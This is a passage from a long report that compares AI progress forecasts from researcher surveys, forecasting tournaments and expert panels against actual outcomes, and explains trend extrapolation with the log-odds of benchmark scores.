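These explanations are compatible, and all of them are reasons not to plan around a single date. If changing "tasks" to "occupations" can move the answer by half a century, few respondents can have based their dates on a worked-out view of the future. The changes between rounds are more informative than the dates, because the wording stayed the same. Both dates have moved earlier since 2022, by 18 years for HLMI and 66 for full automation.

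### The milestones, and what has happened since

The survey's questions about single tasks are more useful for near-term planning. In 2023 AI Impacts asked about 39 tasks. Each respondent saw four, which gave about 250 estimates per task. As in 2016, respondents estimated when a task would be feasible, not when a lab would do it.

The combined forecast gave even odds or better within ten years for all but six of the tasks, and by 2028 for several that matter commercially. The table shows ten tasks, with the year by which respondents thought success at least 50% likely. AI Impacts had put 32 of the 39 to researchers in 2022 as well, and on average their dates moved only one year earlier between the two rounds. The 2016 dates come from the first ESPAI paper, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*

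| Task | Expected in 2016 | Expected in 2023 | When AI did it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a high-school history essay that would get a high grade | 2026 | by 2033 | March 2023 |
| Write a song that passes for a new one by a hit artist | 2027 | by 2028 | Disputable |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing-shop worker | 2022 | by 2033 | Disputable |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a US university mathematics competition | 2050 | by 2033 | November 2025 |
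| Download and fine-tune an open language model without help | not asked | by 2028 | December 2025 |
| Build a payment-processing website from scratch | not asked | by 2028 | Around early 2026, disputable |
| Research and write a high-quality machine learning paper | not asked | 2042 | Disputable |
| Install the electrical wiring in a new home | not asked | 2040 | Not yet |
| Prove theorems publishable in top mathematics journals | 2060 | 2045 | 2026, partly disputable |
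| Solve a long-standing unsolved problem in mathematics | not asked | 2050 (about 2054 in the 2024 round) | September 2026 |

Three of the tasks outside research mathematics have fairly firm dates. GPT-4 earned the top grade in the US history exam that American high-school students take for college credit, and part of that exam is essays. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had a model that scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam papers, where the best human entrant scored 90. Staff at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, got Claude to fine-tune an open model from a request in plain English. (Fine-tuning means giving a finished model some further training for a particular purpose.)

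The disputable cases mostly depend on how strictly one reads the task:

- **The song.** A fake duet by Drake and The Weeknd fooled many listeners in April 2023, before the 2023 round even began, but a person had written it and AI had only imitated the voices.
- **The laundry.** Robots have folded mixed piles of clothes in demonstrations since 2024. Whether any of them matches a shop worker's speed is another matter.
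- **The payment site.** The twelve-hour time horizon that Claude Opus 4.6 reached in February 2026 is probably enough for a simple site, but people will disagree about how secure and complete the site has to be.
- **The machine learning paper.** A leading conference on language processing, ACL, accepted a paper in 2025 that was mostly the work of an AI system called Zochi. People had checked the results and prepared the figures, though, and a single acceptance may not be enough to settle the question.

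The definition of "feasible" is another difficulty. A demonstration proves that a task is feasible, but an undemonstrated task may be feasible too, because the labs may not have tried it. For example, nobody has shown a robot wiring a house, but few companies have had much reason to attempt it.

It is also too early to grade the 2023 round fairly overall. None of its forecast dates has passed yet, so only milestones that arrived early can count against the forecasters so far. About half of all events should happen before the date by which they were judged 50% likely, so how early these milestones arrived matters more than the fact that they were early.

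By that standard the software forecasts look reasonable, since AI reached those milestones two or three years before the latest date respondents had in mind. The mathematics forecasts were decades too late. The 2016 forecast for laundry was too early, unless a slow robot counts. Researchers also got the order wrong. In 2023 they expected AI to be able to wire a house five years before it could prove a theorem fit for a top journal.

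Answers to another 2023 question suggest the same blind spot. When AI Impacts asked respondents to name one of the last occupations machines would take over, 91 named a computer or mathematical job, more than any other kind. Science came second with 77 answers and health care third with 56.

At least one short-range forecast from 2023 can't be checked yet. AI Impacts asked 912 people whether users of typical leading systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a system's choices. Only 20% thought this was more likely than not.

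### Unsolved mathematics

The worst miss was on the last task in the table, for which the survey gave the Millennium Prize problems as an example. These are seven mathematical problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000, and one had been solved by the time of the surveys. In 2023 the combined forecast gave AI even odds of solving a problem of this kind by 2050. *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), a review of recent AI forecasts, gives the December 2024 median as about 2054. Researchers had moved their forecast for this milestone about four years later, while moving their forecast for HLMI five years earlier.

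In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations that describe flowing liquids and gases always have smooth solutions. Mother Jones' *Anthropic staffers sound the alarm—again—on AI catastrophe* (2026) reports that mathematicians working independently, who had also relied on advanced models, claimed credit too. By October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems, according to Todd. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, followed in November and was also made with AI.

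The first of these results, OpenAI's solution, came 21 months after the survey, in the same month that AI Impacts published the researchers' forecast. They had expected it to take about 30 years. The miss is even larger by the survey's own definition, under which a task becomes feasible up to a year before a lab completes it. The solution could have counted as feasible as early as September 2025, nine months after respondents answered.

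Whether AI has met the theorem-proving milestone is slightly less clear. The full wording requires AI to prove publishable theorems routinely and to come up with the theorems itself. AI has solved hundreds of problems, which is surely enough for "routinely", but people posed those problems, so a strict judge might say the milestone has not been met. Even so, the 2045 date forecast in 2023 looks far too late.

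A larger sample would not have corrected the error, because the respondents shared it. If AI Impacts divided up the tasks as it had in 2023, only a fraction of the 1,580 respondents saw the question, but two separate rounds produced answers within four years of each other.

The forecasts also fit badly with each other. In 2024 researchers put HLMI at 2042, so they expected machines to beat people at every task twelve years before a machine solved a famous open problem. A gap that long is hard to believe, because such machines would also be cheaper than people and could work in any number. It is just about defensible, since a machine could be better than every living mathematician and still be unable to solve a problem that had defeated them all.

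Timing may partly explain the miss. OpenAI had released its first reasoning models only three months before the 2024 survey, and few respondents could have known how quickly such models would improve at mathematics. Todd, who also expected much slower progress, says he thought there might be a larger gap between solving difficult problems with known answers and having new insights. Many researchers may have made the same assumption, which was sensible in 2024, when benchmarks consisted of problems that somebody had already solved. Most forecasters outside the survey also underestimated progress in mathematics.

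### Objections to the survey

Critics often point to the low response rate, which Grace says is normal for a survey of this size. An analysis of 199 surveys found a median response rate of 26%, but an expected rate of only about 10% for lists of more than 20,000 people. It matters more whether those who answer differ from those who don't. In 2024 AI Impacts gave people a link to explain why they were declining. Only twelve used it, and two said they wanted to prevent the consequences they expected from this kind of research.

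Her best evidence concerns the survey's most quoted result, the median estimate of at least 5% for the chance that AI leads to human extinction or something similarly bad. In 2023, respondents who had barely thought about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median as the whole group, so the result can't be due to worried people being keener to take part. This answers the objection about the risk estimates but has little bearing on the date forecasts. The known bias in those forecasts comes from a shortage of respondents who had studied in Asia. That group expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest.

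*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that surveys like this may be biased the opposite way, by including too many researchers who are optimistic about their field's potential. Such a bias would make the forecast dates too early. That may be true for robots, but the dates for mathematics were decades too late.

A more serious weakness is that few respondents work at the leading AI companies. AI Impacts concedes that its survey probably underrepresents them, because the companies publish less and less at the six venues from which it takes names. It has no remedy for this, since paying people more or sending more reminders doesn't help if a researcher never appears on the list. The problem grows as more of the companies' work goes unpublished.

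Respondents also have little time to think. In about 15 minutes, they give three numbers for each of four tasks, give dates for HLMI or several occupations, and answer questions on risk and policy. Many don't seem to realise how much their answers differ from other people's. When AI Impacts asked 671 respondents in 2023 how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about HLMI, 44% said "not much" and only 10% said "a lot", although the individual forecasts were spread over many decades.

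Grace accepts that the forecasts are unreliable. She argues that policymakers already rely on guesses about the future, and that the guesses of many informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whoever is in charge. She adds that the right response is often to study the question more carefully rather than act on the exact numbers. This is a good defence of running the survey but a weaker one of using its medians in a plan, because a planner can usually also look at trends in test results, which take time to compile but don't depend on anyone's impressions.

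In January 2024, Jimmys Post's *There's a 5% chance of AI causing humans to go extinct* reported that Grace and her colleagues thought the 2016 round of their survey had done a "fairly good job" on milestones. Émile Torres of Case Western Reserve University objected that many AI experts have a poor track record. The group's case was reasonable at the time, because the tasks whose forecast dates had arrived were mostly games, language and simple programming. The mathematics results have since weakened it considerably.

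### Asking about worries instead of dates

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, argue that ESPAI treats its respondents as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, and that asking them for probabilities hides how varied and uncertain their views are. Their own survey asked mainly about attitudes rather than predictions, including which benefits and harms researchers see, who should be responsible for these, and what worries researchers most.

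The University College London team found researchers to survey through a public archive of papers posted before peer review. It invited 99,516 authors, offered no payment and analysed 4,260 responses, about 50% more than ESPAI had in 2023. The published response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey. Only 5.3% finished it, and the final analysis uses responses from 4.3% of those invited. ESPAI's rate on that last measure was considerably higher, even in 2024.

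Of these researchers, 87% thought that AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks. When an open question asked what worried them most, 11% named malicious use, 10% misuse and 9% misinformation, while only 3% named a threat to humanity's existence. In the 2024 ESPAI, the median respondent put the chance of human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power at 10%. These results can both be accurate, because the surveys asked different questions. Someone can think a catastrophe 10% likely and still worry more about fraud, which is happening now.

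The attitudes survey is of limited use for forecasting because it contains almost no testable predictions. A ministry could use it to learn which harms researchers take seriously, but not what the next model will be able to do. It is also no more current than ESPAI. O'Donovan and colleagues collected responses in June and July 2024, before the first reasoning models, and published the paper in March 2026.

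Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes the most recent and smallest poll of published researchers. The news site Cybernews surveyed 103 of them from 1 to 9 October 2026 about artificial general intelligence, defined as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. This is a much lower bar than HLMI. Of those who answered, 22% said such a system already exists, and another 24% expected one within two years.

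The sample is so small that the true share could easily be 14% or 30% rather than 22%, even if Cybernews had drawn it at random. But the responses show what some researchers thought after the summer's models and the Navier–Stokes result. The ESPAI respondents last answered when the best systems were two generations older.

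## Forecasting tournaments and expert panels scored against outcomes

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned one of the first contests in forecasting AI benchmarks. Professional forecasters competed for $30,000 in prizes by predicting the best score on each of four tests in June of each of the next four years. The best model at the time scored 7% on MATH, a set of problems from high-school mathematics competitions. The combined forecast for June 2022 was 13%, and the actual score was 50%. The forecasters also underestimated the score on MMLU, predicting 57% when the result was 68%. Their other two forecasts were within four points of the results, slightly too low on a test of recognising actions in videos and slightly too high on a test of classifying images altered to fool the model.

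Organisers can grade contests like this within a year or two, whereas most of the dates in the large researcher surveys are still in the future. Three later projects asked more people about more capabilities, and enough of their questions now have answers that we can compare the forecasters with one another.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 80 experts and 89 superforecasters for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The experts came from fields such as AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. The institute rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments, because it wanted to see whether people with opposing views could change each other's minds.

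The participants were asked 172 questions, 38 of which had been resolved by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened. Four of the outcomes concerned AI performance. QuALITY, in the table, tests reading comprehension on long texts.

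| What happened | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| The score AI reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| The score AI reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| The score AI reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Bad luck is a less likely explanation for all four rows of this table than for any one of them. If the outcomes had been independent, the experts' forecasts would imply about a 1-in-500 chance of all four happening, and the superforecasters' about 1 in 32,000. The outcomes weren't independent, but even if they had been certain to happen together or not at all, the experts would have given what happened only an 8.6% chance, and the superforecasters 2.3%.

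The experts did clearly better on AI, but they and the superforecasters were almost equally accurate over all 38 questions. The most and least accurate groups were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that could be due to chance. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and knowing a lot about AI didn't help with those.

The experts' smaller errors on AI may owe as much to general optimism about new technology as to knowledge of how language models work. They were also more optimistic than superforecasters about climate technology, where their forecasts were less accurate. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air a year and experts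 expected 0.60 million, but the total was 0.01 million.

A sample of educated members of the public did far worse than the tournament's participants, scoring at about the participants' 3rd percentile. But individual participants, whether experts or superforecasters, did not beat a rule that assumed nothing would change or one that continued the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation, much more than the difference between experts and superforecasters. A planner with access to a mixed group therefore gains more by combining its forecasts than by working out whom to trust.

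### The AI Digest survey

AI Digest, which publishes explainers and demonstrations of AI, ran a survey from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 that asked people to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) report in *AI 2025 Forecasts* that 421 people took part. They competed for places on a public leaderboard.

Most participants came through AI Digest's newsletter or its posts on X, so they already followed AI closely. According to Epoch AI, which published the results with the organisers, 73% had some professional or academic experience of AI, and four-fifths of those had five years or less. Half expected HLMI by 2030, twelve years earlier than the combined forecast of published researchers surveyed at about the same time. A sceptic would have predicted that this group would greatly overestimate a single year's progress.

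Five of the questions were about benchmarks:

- **RE-Bench** has seven open-ended machine learning problems, such as making a piece of code run faster. A score of 0 means no improvement on the starting code, and 1 matches a strong human solution.
- **SWE-bench Verified** has 500 real problems from Python software projects.
- **Cybench** has 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions.
- **OSWorld** has several hundred everyday computer tasks, such as adding page numbers to a document.
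- **FrontierMath** was the same mathematics benchmark that LEAP later used.

The last row of the next table gives the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, meaning what they would earn in a year at their current rate.

| Measure | Best value when the survey ran | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
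| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Company revenue | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The benchmark forecasts look impressive, especially for FrontierMath, partly because many people answered after OpenAI announced o3, three weeks into the survey. The organisers estimated o3's score on FrontierMath at 24%, twelve times the previous best. Binksmith and colleagues point out that the median forecast from people who answered before the announcement was below 24%, so o3 had passed their figure for the end of 2025 before 2025 began. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* shows that 275 of the 413 people on the leaderboard answered after the announcement. Without them, the survey would have missed by a wide margin, in the same direction as the 2022 tournament.

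The RE-Bench forecast may also have been a little lower, relative to what the best models could score, than it looks. The recorded outcome is Gemini 3 Pro's score on five of the seven problems. Nobody had tested Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2, and either could have scored higher.

SWE-bench Verified is the one benchmark for which the group's forecast was too high. Respondents argued that labs train hard for this test and that scores usually climb quickly once they pass the halfway point. Epoch AI thinks both arguments were sound and is slightly puzzled that scores stopped near 80%. Only 5 to 10% of the questions are probably faulty, and models have between them solved 87% of the problems. The group may have been unlucky.

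Epoch AI found two weaknesses in the reasons people gave for their Cybench forecasts. Some said the tasks were hard without looking at how fast scores had been rising. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test for fear of scrutiny. The survey also added to the error by giving 35% as the best score so far. A US government institute had already measured 45% for o1, but the organisers didn't know this. If respondents had added the same 27 points to the right starting figure, they would have forecast 72% and been off by 10 points instead of 20.

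### Why the revenue forecast missed

Revenue was nearly twice the forecast, although these respondents were probably more bullish about AI than almost any other group. Epoch AI considered whether they had confused annualised revenue with the total for the year, but found little sign of that in the 33 written reasons. Nine clearly referred to annualised revenue, two referred to the full year, and the rest were too vague to tell.

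An outdated baseline again explains part of the error. The $4.7 billion baseline used an August 2024 figure for OpenAI, and by December the true total was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the baseline. The same multiple of $6.4 billion is about $22 billion, so the old figure accounts for at most two-fifths of the miss. The rest is growth that respondents didn't expect. Many wrote that revenue would double or triple in a year, but it rose by a factor of 4.8.

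Epoch AI suggests that people forecast benchmarks better because they have more good data on them. That is surely part of the reason, but the scale matters too. A percentage can't go above 100, which limits how wrong a forecast of 60% can look. Revenue has no ceiling to limit the error when forecasters misjudge its growth rate. Counting benchmark failures instead of successes partly corrects for this difference. The median respondent expected the best model to fail 38% of the Cybench tasks, and it failed 18%, an error of about a factor of two, as for revenue.

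These well-informed enthusiasts made their largest error in underestimating revenue, which is closer than any test score to what planners care about. However, they overestimated public concern about technology. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technological change as the country's most important problem, up from about 0.4%, but only 0.6% did.

### Dangerous capabilities and the virology test

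Survey respondents also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise the risk ratings it gives its own models. The median estimate was 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Epoch AI counts all three as having happened. The forecasts' average Brier score, which measures error, is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 that someone would get by answering 50% every time.

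That verdict depends heavily on the weapons question. OpenAI replaced its rating system in April 2025, and in May Binksmith and colleagues said they wouldn't be able to settle the question. Epoch AI later settled it as a yes because GPT-5.2 seemed to meet the old standard. Without the question, the average penalty falls to 0.14, which is respectable. Three questions are too few to show much either way.

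Respondents who doubted the weapons rating would rise mostly argued that models couldn't invent new threats, and Epoch AI agrees. But a model could also reach the higher rating by giving meaningful help to someone with basic training, which these respondents had not expected so soon.

Biology specialists made a similar mistake. In a study published in July 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked biology and biosecurity experts, as well as superforecasters, when an AI would match a team of top virologists on a test of practical laboratory problems. Most said after 2030. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had already done it by the time the forecasts came out. These experts knew far more about viruses than AI Digest's readers did, but the answer depended on how quickly language models were improving, which they had no special advantage in predicting.

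### The 2026 edition

AI Digest and the AI Futures Project closed a second survey on 25 January 2026, with questions on benchmarks, revenue, public opinion and how much AI speeds up work. They will resolve the questions after the end of the year. Matching questions on Manifold, a prediction market where people bet play money, give an early indication. On *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score by Dec 31, 2026?*, traders at one point put the chance of a score below 70% at 65% and the chance of 90% or more at about 4%. GPT-6 Astra has since scored 98%.

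Traders on Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* put the chance of a doubling time under four and a half months at about 70%. The longer-run average was six or seven months. Forecasters who expected one measure to accelerate could evidently still be surprised by another. These odds come from traders, not from the survey, and may be better or worse than the survey's answers.

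### What LEAP's panelists expected

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel is the best test of whether a forecaster's profession matters, because several kinds of experts answer the same questions at the same time. According to Murphy and colleagues, the 339 experts in the first three waves included 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Twenty of the industry group worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or the chipmaker Nvidia. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey and the median superforecaster spent 90, although the institute pays superforecasters half as much as experts.

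The table lists the capability questions that now have outcomes to compare with the forecasts. The outcomes come from the Forecasting Research Institute and Todd's review of recent forecasts.

| Question | Asked | Best value at the time | Median expert | What has happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score by end of 2025 | Summer 2025 | 19% | 31% | About 41% |
| FrontierMath score by end of 2027 | Summer 2025 | 19% | 55% | 94% by September 2026 |
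| FrontierMath score by end of 2030 | Summer 2025 | 19% | 75% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Chance that AI solves, or helps substantially to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by end of 2027 | Summer 2025 | None solved by AI | 10% | Solved in September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) score by end of 2026 | November–December 2025 | About 7% | 14% | 53% by end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon by end of 2026 | April–May 2026 | 1.5 hours | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |

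The first FrontierMath forecast was reasonable. Panelists also gave a score that they thought had a one-in-four chance of being exceeded by the end of 2025, and the median of these scores was 41.3%, just above the actual result. The longer forecasts were much worse. The corresponding median for the end of 2030 was 93%, and a model had passed it by September 2026, about fourteen months into a forecast period of five and a half years.

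Respondents to AI Digest's survey had forecast 40% for the end of 2025, about half a year before LEAP's experts forecast 31% for the same benchmark and date. The experts had more recent information, but their forecast was less accurate. This may be partly because they saw a lower baseline. LEAP's panelists were shown 19%, the best score in Epoch AI's own tests, while AI Digest's later respondents were shown the organisers' estimate of 24% for o3. In August 2025 a version of Gemini 2.5 reached 29%, nearly the median expert's forecast for the end of the year.

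In their written reasons, LEAP respondents with low forecasts said that the fastest progress was over, that good mathematical training data was scarce, or that companies had little commercial interest in mathematics. One mathematician doubted that language models could ever excel at it, because advanced mathematics needs conceptual creativity. Respondents with high forecasts pointed out that reasoning models were still new and that mathematics problems are convenient for training because their answers are easy to check. One looked at older benchmarks, noted that MATH scores had risen from 7% in 2021 to 72% in 2023, and thought a FrontierMath score of 70–80% or more was plausible by 2028. This was among the better arguments, but the forecast was still too cautious by well over a year.

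### A famous problem and fifteen hard ones

In January 2025, the head of Google DeepMind said that his company and a group of mathematicians were close to solving one of the Millennium Prize problems and expected to finish within 12 to 18 months. Reporters later identified the problem as Navier–Stokes. Panelists with high forecasts on the Millennium Prize question often treated his statement as strong evidence. Most of those with low forecasts ignored it or distrusted it as company talk, and one cited the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, who said in June 2025 that AI was very far from saying anything serious about the problems.

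OpenAI, not Google DeepMind, published a solution to Navier–Stokes about fourteen months after the panel answered. The median expert had put the chance of AI solving one of the problems at 10% by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Those forecasts were far too low, but better than the median date of about 2054 that published researchers had given a few months earlier. LEAP's question was easier because it also counted AI that only helped substantially. The panel disagreed widely about 2030, with a quarter of the experts giving at least an even chance and another quarter giving 10% or less, though the different professions gave similar answers.

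Forecasts failed fastest on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of very difficult programming problems. The median expert predicted a score of 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed on 20 December 2025, GPT-5.2 scored 33%. According to Todd, the best score at the end of that month was 53%.

A reader who commented on the institute's post pointed out that the set has only 15 problems. When panelists answered, the leading models had each solved one, and GPT-5.2 later solved five. The median expert expected the best model to solve about two by the end of 2026, and a score of 53% would mean solving eight. The commenter also said that GPT-5.2 solved only two problems that no model had solved before, so its score exaggerates how much the field as a whole had advanced. Each problem moves the score by almost seven points, so a careful forecaster should have allowed for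 large jumps, but the median forecast was still clearly too low.

### Time horizons, revenue and work

The Forecasting Research Institute found that experts, superforecasters and the public gave almost the same forecasts for the 80% time horizon at the end of 2026, with medians of 3.4, 3.5 and 3 hours respectively. METR's May result for Claude Mythos Preview exceeded the public's median more than seven months before that date. In October, Todd judged that the time horizon was on course to reach six hours by the end of the year.

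The panel also forecast when the horizon would reach eight hours, and here the groups differed. Experts thought this was 50% likely by 2030, superforecasters by 2028 and the public by 2037. Growing from about three hours to eight takes less than one and a half doublings, or eight to ten months even at the longer-run average of one doubling every six or seven months. Even the superforecasters therefore seem to have assumed that progress would slow sharply. The question may also be hard to settle, because METR's set of tasks is close to saturation.

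Revenue surprised forecasters again in 2026. Todd reports that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of the year, and that the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. So far this miss is smaller in relative terms than the one in AI Digest's survey, but it will grow if revenue keeps rising until December.

Most panelists expected AI to assist with about 4% of work by the end of 2025, which was again too low, as the figure was 5.7%. They had started from an outdated baseline of 2%, about half the revised figure, and expected the share to double. If the estimates are comparable, the share grew by only about 40%, so the panelists overestimated how fast people would take up AI, and their forecast was too low because their baseline was too low.

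### Specialists and generalists

In LEAP, Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists, and few of those differences were statistically significant. Experts as a whole and superforecasters also gave similar answers on FrontierMath. Because their forecasts were so similar, none of these groups can have been much more accurate than the others on the questions that have since been resolved.

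The industry group may have had less inside knowledge of coming models than expected, because only about a quarter of its members worked at the five leading companies, and employees with inside information sometimes skip the relevant questions. Everyone else relied on the same papers and public scores. Experts and superforecasters who start from the same baseline and recent results will probably make similar forecasts, and if that shared information is misleading, their forecasts will probably be wrong in similar ways.

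Where experts and superforecasters have disagreed, the experts have usually expected more progress, and so far they have usually been more accurate. In the 2022 tournament, experts gave the AI outcomes 2.5 times the probability that superforecasters did. Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated recent progress the most. On FrontierMath, the public was further off than the experts, with a median forecast of 50% for 2030 against the experts' 75%.

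That advantage may be disappearing. Superforecasters gave a shorter timeline than experts for the eight-hour horizon, and between summer 2025 and spring 2026 they raised their estimates of AI's long-run impact on society about twice as much as experts did. They took several years to correct a repeated error, although people who regularly check their forecasts should do so quickly.

Superforecasters may also have underestimated how soon AI would match them at forecasting. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) discusses a LEAP question about when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, a running test of forecasting skill. The median superforecaster expected this by 2028. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reports that a July analysis by the Forecasting Research Institute suggested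 AI had already matched them. The forecast hasn't failed yet, because it was about AI beating superforecasters rather than matching them. Good Judgment, the company that recruits and employs superforecasters, also complained that short summaries of the survey left out much of what its members had said.

A question about driverless vehicles, which has yet to be resolved, will be a fairer test of the two groups. Experts expected these vehicles to provide 7% of American ride-hailing trips in 2027 and 20% in 2030, while superforecasters expected 2% and 8%. The outcome depends on regulation, manufacturing and winter weather as well as on software. If the experts are more accurate here too, it will be harder to attribute their record to general optimism, which made their forecasts about climate technology less accurate.

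Expertise in a test's subject hasn't helped forecasters much, as the virology forecasts showed. Following AI results closely may help more. AI Digest's respondents were junior and self-selected, yet they forecast FrontierMath results more accurately than a panel of prominent experts. But the two surveys ran at different times with different baselines, and one accurate forecast might be luck.

Expecting rapid long-run progress didn't make forecasters more accurate either. In AI Digest's survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than those who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. This weakens what the AI Futures Project calls a naive reading of the good benchmark forecasts, that the world is on course for HLMI around 2030. Similarly, the 2022 tournament found no relation between people's short-term accuracy and their views of the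 risks by 2100. A good record over one year is a reason to trust someone's forecast for the next year, but little reason to adopt their long-term views.

### Too low, or merely too sure

When forecasters' ranges are too narrow, outcomes fall both above and below them, and the remedy is to widen the ranges. Widening helps only a little if the forecasts are consistently too high or consistently too low, in which case forecasters need to shift the whole forecast.

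There is good evidence that people are overconfident when they forecast AI progress. Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher who collected people's forecasts about AI, reported this in 2025. LEAP's longer-range FrontierMath forecasts were also overconfident. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the score at the end of 2027 would fall between 38% and 70%.

But the score would have been above that range even if the range had been twice as wide. Doubling the distance from the median of 55% on each side gives a range of 21% to 85%, and the score had reached 94% by September 2026.

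The other results show the same tendency. The 2022 tournament, AI Digest's survey and LEAP produced twelve capability forecasts whose outcomes are already clear (counting FrontierMath only once for LEAP and leaving out the unfinished time-horizon question). Eleven of the twelve were too low, two of them only slightly. The exception was the forecast for SWE-bench Verified. If forecasts were equally likely to be too high or too low, eleven or more of the twelve would be too low about 0.3% of the time.

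That figure overstates the case because the twelve forecasts aren't independent. Better reasoning models raised scores in both mathematics and programming, and four of the forecasts concern the same few years after 2022. One could argue that a single piece of bad luck, the arrival of reasoning models, explains many of the errors.

The dates count against this explanation. LEAP's panelists forecast LiveCodeBench Pro more than a year after the first reasoning models came out, and they still expected models to solve one more problem when they soon solved several more. The 2022 forecasts and those in Steinhardt's contest were already too low before reasoning models existed. Forecasts have been too low through at least two different sources of progress, so a forecaster today has good reason to raise predictions of the best model's score.

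The adjustment shouldn't apply to every forecast about AI. Public concern rose much less than AI Digest's respondents expected, and AI-assisted work seems to have grown more slowly than LEAP's panelists thought. It also shouldn't apply to benchmarks near their ceiling, because a forecaster who adds ten points to 88% will be wrong however much the models improve. Forecasters underestimate progress most where models still have plenty of room to improve and answers are easy to check, which is also where companies can train their models most effectively.

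## Trend extrapolation and AI forecasters as alternatives to asking experts

Asking experts is expensive. LEAP pays each expert $2,000 a year, so its fees would total about $680,000 a year if all 339 experts from the first three waves answered every survey. Anyone with a spreadsheet can extend the trend in published test results in an afternoon, and some AI forecasting systems answer questions for a few dollars each. An expert panel is worth its cost only if it is more accurate than these cheaper methods or can answer questions they can't.

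### From a date to a score

Trend extrapolation usually takes three steps:

1. Plot the scores of record-setting models against their release dates, using a measure without a ceiling such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and fit a straight line. For time horizons, plot the logarithm, because a quantity that doubles at regular intervals then forms a straight line.
2. Extend the line to the date in question.
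3. Convert the index value on that date into a score on a particular benchmark, using an S-shaped curve.

The curve is S-shaped because a benchmark can't separate models that are all much too weak for it, or all much too strong. Scores stay near zero at first, climb steeply once models can do some of the tasks, and level off near the maximum. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the ECI, use the simplest curve of this kind:

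log-odds of the score = a × (C − D)

Here C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, both on the same scale, and a is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Ho and colleagues estimated these numbers from 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They used no dates in the calculation, so they didn't assume the steady rise in capability that they found.

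The odds are the share of tasks a model gets right divided by the share it gets wrong, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A score of 20%, for example, means odds of 0.25 and log-odds of −1.39.

| Change in score | In percentage points | In log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 2% to 4% | 2 | 0.71 |
| 10% to 12% | 2 | 0.20 |
| 10% to 20% | 10 | 0.81 |

Going from 2% to 4% is therefore almost as big a step in log-odds as going from 10% to 20%, and three and a half times as big as going from 10% to 12%. Forecasters who add percentage points miss this. Suppose the best score on a new benchmark rises from 2% to 4% in six months. Adding two points every six months gives a forecast of 12% after two more years, while adding 0.71 to the log-odds each time gives 42%.

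The whole calculation might go as follows. A model with an ECI score of 150 gets 10% on some benchmark, and a model with a score of 154 gets 20%. The log-odds have risen by 0.81 over four index points, or about 0.2 per point. If the index rises by 15 points in the next year, the log-odds go from −1.39 to 1.65, which is a score of 84%. If it rises by only 8 points, the score is 56%. (A real forecast would fit the curve to many models, since two scores could easily mislead.)

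### Choosing the slope

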